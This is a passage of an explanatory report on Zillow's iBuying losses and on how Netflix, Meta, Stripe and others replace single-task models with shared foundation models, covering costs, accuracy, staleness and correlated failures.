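Zillow's explanation was that house prices were far less predictable than it had expected. The sequence of events partly supports this, as its forecasts were too low at the start of 2021 and apparently too high by the autumn. But prices were still rising in most markets that year, and Zillow could have responded to the unpredictability by buying fewer homes.

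The renovation backlog helps explain why Zillow's home sales brought in $1.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the expected $1.45 billion. Holding a home cost about $225 a day, according to a Business Insider report quoted in the complaint, so a three-month delay would cost about $20,000. But Zillow attributed the write-down to the prices it had paid for homes. The backlog seems to have come partly from the rush to buy. Executives blamed shortages of labour and materials, while a contractor told Business Insider that Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting when a rival paid $2.25.

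The investors blame "Project Ketchup", an internal push to catch up with Opendoor, the largest iBuyer. They allege that Zillow automatically raised the prices its models and analysts had set. A former data scientist said these increases raised offers by an average of 7% to 8% between May and July 2021. A former analyst said he priced a home at $800,000 and the software added $75,000, which he could not remove. He said that by September, 90% of offers included such an increase.

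The average increase is close to the 8% write-down, so the increases may explain the loss. However, a price forecast that was eight points too high would have produced the same loss, and the increases may themselves have been forecasts. The analyst believed they reflected where Zillow's machine learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, which would mean that a model failed. The data scientist described a deliberate decision to buy aggressively and accept more risk, with no change to the underlying algorithms. In that case, managers overruled a model that may have been working.

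The analyst's other evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from homes that had failed to sell. When he reviewed them, he always found that they would have sold at his original price. But unsold homes are the most likely to be overpriced, so such a review would find overpayments even at a well-run company.

None of these claims has been tested at trial. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027. Zillow (2026) is seeking Supreme Court review and has told the Court that the lead investor misstates the evidence.

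Whatever raised the prices, the growth target was probably the main reason the loss was so large. If Zillow had lost $31,000 per home while still buying at its first-quarter pace, the third-quarter write-down would have been about $58 million instead of $304 million. The alleged increases would also have been much more dangerous than a shop manager's override, which loses a little money if the manager misjudges one product, because a rule in the software changes thousands of offers in the same direction and the analysts had no way to override it.

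### Limiting the exposure

Zillow's rivals, which include Opendoor and Offerpad, faced the same market, but Buchak and colleagues note that they appear to have reduced their purchases in late 2021. This suggests that Zillow could have avoided much of its loss with the same model by buying less when its forecasts became unreliable. It doesn't show that the rivals had better models or a sound business. A few months of caution is a short test, and the 5% spread comes from years in which most house prices were stable or rising.

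An iBuyer can spot trouble before its homes resell, because it knows within days what share of owners accept its offers. In the hot-market example, that share jumps from 25% to 60% as the overpayment grows. In August 2021, Zillow's finance chief attributed rapid gains in this rate to better pricing models. A sudden rise can also mean that the offers have become too generous, so it is a good reason for the company to slow its purchases until some of the homes have sold.

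Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, propose changing the contract instead, so that part of the seller's payment depends on the resale price. An iBuyer that values a $300,000 home at $315,000 might pay $270,000 at once and the rest of the resale price, less its fee, after the resale. If the home then sold for $300,000, the seller would get another $30,000 before the fee, rather than $45,000, and would gain nothing from the inflated estimate. Zhang and colleagues find that this could substantially improve iBuyers' profits. However, sellers would have to wait for some of their money and share the risk of a falling market, and many of them chose an iBuyer to avoid both.

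## Replacing many single-task models with one shared model

Zillow used one valuation both to inform homeowners and to buy houses. Netflix, Meta and Stripe reuse what their models learn on a much larger scale. Each has built a shared model, which is a large model trained on pooled data to handle several tasks that used to have separate models. All three report better predictions, and Meta also reports lower computing costs. But shared models go out of date too, and a change to one can affect every task that depends on it.

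### Netflix: one viewing history, many rankings

Netflix chooses the rows on each member's homepage and the titles in each row. *One model to rule recommendations* (Feng, 2025) describes how the company previously used separate models to rank rows, rank videos, find unwatched shows and suggest titles a member was already watching. All of these models relied on the same viewing history, but each turned it into slightly different inputs, and building a model for a new use largely meant starting again. For example, one model might count a member's actions, while another counted them within several time windows.

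The shared model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It learns to predict what a member will do next from a sequence of past events, including details such as the title, the device and how long they watched. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, report training on 2 trillion such events in each cycle. ZenML's *Integrating Foundation Models into Production Personalization Systems* (2025) reports that Netflix trains the model from scratch monthly and updates it daily. It also describes three ways for a task to use the model. The simplest relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a member or a title.

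| How a task uses the shared model | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its embeddings as inputs | Cheap and easy to add | Embeddings can be out of date |
| Includes it as a component | Uses the member's latest history | Larger, slower and more complicated |
| Fine-tunes its own copy | Fits the task's own data and goal | Another model to maintain |

Most tasks therefore still have their own model, though a smaller one. Netflix saves work by no longer learning members' tastes separately for each task, but neither account quantifies the saving.

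The evidence on accuracy is also indirect. Xu and colleagues ran a billion-parameter model alongside live traffic for a week, without showing its recommendations to members. It ranked titles 7% to 23% better, depending on the task, than a much smaller version of the shared model. The result therefore supports making a shared model bigger rather than replacing separate models with one.

*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of replacement, since it used one transformer to build the whole Netflix homepage. In a live test against the existing system, the transformer raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24% and cut response time by 20%. It still chose from rows and titles that the existing system had selected, so Netflix could not have switched that system off completely.

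*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) starts from a language model instead. Netflix trained the model first on its catalogue and members' behaviour, then on ranking titles. It beat the existing ranker with about a fortieth of the labelled examples in that last stage, but the gain on the main measure in a four-week live test was only 0.006%. The two tests may have used different measures, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, the larger gain came from a fairly small model that Netflix trained from scratch for a single page, which suggests that merging the stages of one product may be worth more than building one model for everything.

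### Meta: fewer models, but not one

Meta expected its number of advertising models to grow substantially as it added products and adapted to new privacy practices. *Meta Lattice* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes thousands of combinations of product area and goal, each of which would traditionally have had its own model.

Lattice groups these combinations. It puts news ads and video ads together because they share users, but may keep Marketplace separate because its items are different. It also separates clicks and likes from purchases, whose labels arrive later. Within a group, the tasks share most of the model, and each task has its own small output layer.

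The largest models are too slow to answer live requests, so they run in the background and store embeddings for the users and ads most likely to be needed. A smaller model uses these embeddings as inputs for a few hours. Meta (2025) describes a similar transfer of learning from GEM, its largest advertising model, to the models that serve ads. Meta's *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) also separates heavy background modelling from light live ranking.

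Luo and colleagues tested what happens when Meta merges two click models for different parts of its products.

| | Prediction error, product A | Prediction error, product B | Billion operations per training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | Baseline | Baseline | 32 |
| Merged model | 0.15% worse | 0.36% better | about 20 |
| Merged model with an extra training objective | 0.13% better | 0.46% better | about 21 |

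Luo and colleagues consider a change of 0.01% significant at Meta's scale, so the plain merger did significant harm to product A. A team that looked only at the average of the two products would have accepted that version. The extra objective, which rewards predictions that rise and fall with actual outcomes across both products, fixed the problem with little extra computing. The merger saved only about 4% of the parameters, because the merged model still needs the large embedding tables.

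Across the advertising models where Meta deployed Lattice, the company's main revenue-related measures rose by 10% and conversions by 6%, while the computing capacity needed fell by 20%. Luo and colleagues attribute 36% of the revenue-related gain, or about 3.6 percentage points, to how they grouped the tasks. Much of the rest came from changes such as better network design and input selection, some of which might have improved separate models too. The capacity saving is stronger evidence for sharing because it came entirely from running fewer models and sharing their computation.

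### Stripe: a large gain on one kind of fraud

Stripe trained its payments model on tens of billions of transactions. The model turns each payment into an embedding. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, the context it uses includes recent activity by the buyer, card, device and merchant. *Stripe's foundation model for payments* (ashyadav, 2025) explains that the model is self-supervised, so it learns from the transactions without needing a fraud label for each one. Models for particular tasks, such as fraud or disputes, can then use the embeddings.

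This approach was not certain to work. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, told The Stack that payments resemble language in some ways but have fewer distinct tokens and less context.

The reported success is in detecting card testing, in which criminals make many small payments to find out which stolen cards work. Detection of attacks on large businesses rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe's announcement gives the gain as 64%, which is the relative increase. A detector can catch more attacks by flagging more payments, so the improvement is hard to judge without knowing how many legitimate payments Stripe blocked.

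It is also unclear how much the new model replaced. WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* describes one large model replacing a set of hand-built ones. Stripe's announcement makes the narrower claim that the company would deploy the model across its payments products to improve them. Neither source gives computing or maintenance costs, so the case for Stripe's model is based on accuracy.

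### How many tasks make sharing worthwhile

Suppose a company has n tasks. A separate model costs s a year for each, including a share of the cost of building it. A shared model costs F a year however many tasks use it, plus a for each adaptation:

separate models = n × s

shared model = F + n × a

Suppose each single-task model costs s, and a shared model costs F plus a for each task it handles. The shared model is cheaper when the number of tasks, n, is greater than F / (s − a). If s is $300,000, F is $3 million and a is $100,000, the break-even number is 15 tasks.

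| Tasks | Separate models, per year | Shared model, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 15 | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 30 | $9.0 million | $6.0 million |

This resembles the minimum viable scale of a vision system, except that the fixed cost is spread over tasks instead of workers. Sharing can also pay for itself through better predictions. If better predictions add $100,000 of value per task, the company breaks even with only ten tasks.

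But the adaptations have to be cheap. A larger model usually costs more to run, and an extra $100,000 of running costs per task would double the break-even number to 30. At $200,000, the shared model would never be cheaper. Li and colleagues at Netflix found that running costs rise roughly in proportion to the size of the model and the length of its input. They reduced the running cost by about two-thirds, with almost no loss of accuracy, by cutting the description of each member's history from about 5,000 tokens to 1,700. Meta (2026) describes a similar trade-off between model complexity, response speed and cost.

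Savings estimates can easily leave out the cost of validation. If the company updates its shared model every month and spends $5,000 checking each of 30 tasks, it pays $1.8 million a year, more than half of the $3 million it hoped to save. A company with separate models can update and check only the ones that no longer work well.

Large technology companies probably have enough tasks to justify a shared model. LinkedIn's 360Brew, a model with 150 billion parameters, covers more than 30 tasks that each had a dedicated model. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) reports results on past data that are comparable to or better than those of the dedicated models. But LinkedIn had not yet put the model into production, and a model that large could be expensive to run for every task.

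### Models that arrive already trained

A company may not have to pay the fixed cost F if someone else has built the model. Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, trained on large collections of time series, can forecast a new one without further training. TabPFN does the same for tables. With F close to zero, a shared model can be worthwhile even for a single task.

Chronos rescales a time series, assigns each value to a numbered bin and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. TimesFM works with blocks of consecutive values. TabPFN was trained on millions of artificial tables, each with its own relationship between inputs and outcomes. A user gives it labelled rows and the rows to predict, and it infers the relationship as it makes the predictions.

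A lender can therefore keep such a model current partly by giving it newer data. It could replace last year's loans with this year's without changing the weights. The lender would avoid retraining but would still have to wait to find out who defaulted and check that the new predictions are good. The model may also need to process thousands of old loans to assess a new one, so prediction can take more computation than with a small model trained for the purpose.

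A shared model can sometimes match models trained for each dataset. Amazon's researchers tested Chronos on 27 datasets left out of its training, and it was about as accurate as models trained on each one. For tables, pretrained models kept up with conventional ones only on smaller datasets in the time-based tests of the *Beyond IID* benchmark described earlier, so a clinic with records of 2,000 patients has more reason to try one than a bank with ten million loans. Retailers also have a middle option, which is to train a single model on thousands of their own products.

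Information about the test period can leak into a forecasting model's training even if its developers never included the test series. Suppose a model pretrained on many cities' electricity demand up to 2023 is tested on another city's demand in 2022. It may have learned about that year's cold spell from neighbouring cities, whereas a single-task model trained on the city's data up to 2021 could not have. The pretrained model would look better for a reason that won't help it forecast next winter. A fair test uses only data from after the pretrained model's training ended.

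Chronos clearly outperformed other methods on datasets whose earlier values were in its training data. That advantage is legitimate if the training data also includes the company's own series, but it is a poor guide to performance on new series. TabPFN largely avoids this problem by training on artificial tables, although some later versions also train on real ones, which reintroduces the risk.

### Does sharing prevent ageing?

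A shared model can be less brittle where a single task has little data. In Xu and colleagues' test, the billion-parameter model's largest gain was 28%, on new titles for which it had no learned entry. For these, it could use their descriptions and what it had learned about similar titles. Meta's product B also gained more from merging than product A, which fits the idea that B's smaller model had more to learn from A's larger one.

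But pooling more past data doesn't give a model information about what will be popular next week. In GenRec, the last stage of training improved ranking by 35% to 50% when the underlying Netflix model was new, and by about 80% two weeks later. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain at two weeks partly to the underlying model going out of date. If the fully trained ranker performed equally well throughout, the underlying model got 17% to 25% worse. This rough estimate suggests that a shared model can become outdated quickly without frequent updates.

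How much accuracy is lost by using old stored results depends on the task. Xu and colleagues measured this loss for results up to 48 hours old. They also tried training the model to predict several future choices instead of only the next one. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right title always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| | Long-term taste | Short-term viewing | Viewing driven by time or availability |
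|---|---|---|---|
| Change with 48-hour-old results | at most −4% | −41% | −18% |
| Effect of the new training, 48-hour-old results | +22% | +28% | +28% |
| Effect of the new training, live results | +20% | worse | worse |

Daily updates would be good enough for recommending films that suit someone's long-term taste, but not for predicting what they want to watch tonight. The new training method helped every task with stored results but harmed two of the three tasks with live results. A company that used a single version of the model everywhere would have to decide which tasks lose accuracy.

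Xu and colleagues suggest using their measurements to decide where a bigger model would help. But predictions of long-term taste, which they estimated were already close to their limit, improved the most of the three when the model grew. Testing a bigger model on each task is probably safer than relying on the estimated limit.

*Realizing Scaling Laws in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on a stream of new data can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Wang and colleagues found daily training from scratch too expensive for GenPage. Instead, they update it each day on a mixture of new and older data and fully retrain it from time to time. They also warn that the model could degrade if it keeps learning from pages it generated itself.

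### When one change reaches every task

Retraining a shared model can break the models that use its embeddings, even if the new version is better. A recommender often scores a title by multiplying each number in the member's embedding by the matching number in the title's embedding and adding the results. Suppose the member's embedding is (1, 0) and the title's is (0.8, 0.6), which gives a score of 0.8. After retraining, they might be (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The score is still 0.8, but another model that relies on the member's first number now gets 0 instead of 1.

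*Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (Zielnicki and Hsiao, 2025) gives the example of a task that samples 10 million members a day and trains on three months of data, which requires about 900 million embeddings. If the shared model changed completely every day, Netflix would have to recalculate them all daily. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) notes that the alternative, retraining every dependent model at the same time, is often impractical.

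Zielnicki and Hsiao instead rotate each new set of embeddings to line up with an earlier one, which leaves the scores unchanged. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, members' embeddings from two weeks apart had an average similarity of 0.82 after the rotation, compared with 0.01 before it. After four weeks it was 0.75. The rotation removes the arbitrary differences between versions, but people's tastes and the model's representation of them still change, so models that use the embeddings eventually need retraining.

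Faults can spread in the same way. Suppose 30 separate models each have a 1% chance of a bad release in any month, and the company can handle up to three failures at once by switching to simpler rules. If the failures are independent, four or more will happen together about once in 4,500 months. A shared model with the same 1% risk would fail on all 30 tasks about once in 100 months. Both setups average 0.3 failed tasks a month, but the shared model's failures happen together, so they always exceed the three the company can handle.

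This exaggerates the difference, because separate models often rely on the same data and can fail together too. A company with one shared model can also test it much more thoroughly. Even so, an average accuracy score may not reveal harm to a particular task, as Meta's merger showed. In the GenPage test, engagement rose, but the mix of titles, such as the balance between new and established ones, shifted in ways Netflix had not intended. Wang and colleagues don't consider these shifts necessarily bad but plan to investigate them.

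Letting each task switch versions separately limits the damage from a faulty version. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a store that keeps different versions of embeddings, so a task can adopt a new one when it is ready and go back immediately if results get worse. Netflix may have to maintain several versions at once, which loses some of the simplicity of sharing. Switching separately also works only if each task has its own tests, and if labels arrive late, a fault may not be discovered until most tasks have switched.

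### Where separate models are still the better choice

A company with five unrelated tasks would gain little from building a shared model. In the cost example, it would pay $2 million a year more, and training a model to detect sepsis would do little to help it price houses. A pretrained model could still be worth trying for either task, because testing one costs little.

Separate models also suit tasks that need approval or expensive validation. If 30 medical devices shared an underlying model, an improvement intended for one device could require new tests for all of them. Their makers could keep using the old version, but they would have to maintain it, and after a few years they might be running almost as many versions as they once had models.

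A shared model is less likely to improve on a well-tuned model for a task that has a lot of its own data, as the results on large tables suggest. A larger model may also be too slow or expensive for decisions that must be made very quickly or cheaply. In that case, the company can use the large model to train a small one, as Meta does, and use the small one for live decisions.

A company that moves to a shared model can keep separate models for the tasks where a failure would be most expensive. At $300,000 a year each, five would cost $1.5 million, half of what sharing saves across 30 tasks in the example. A simple model that the company rarely retrains would be cheaper, and may be good enough for a few hours while engineers repair the shared one.
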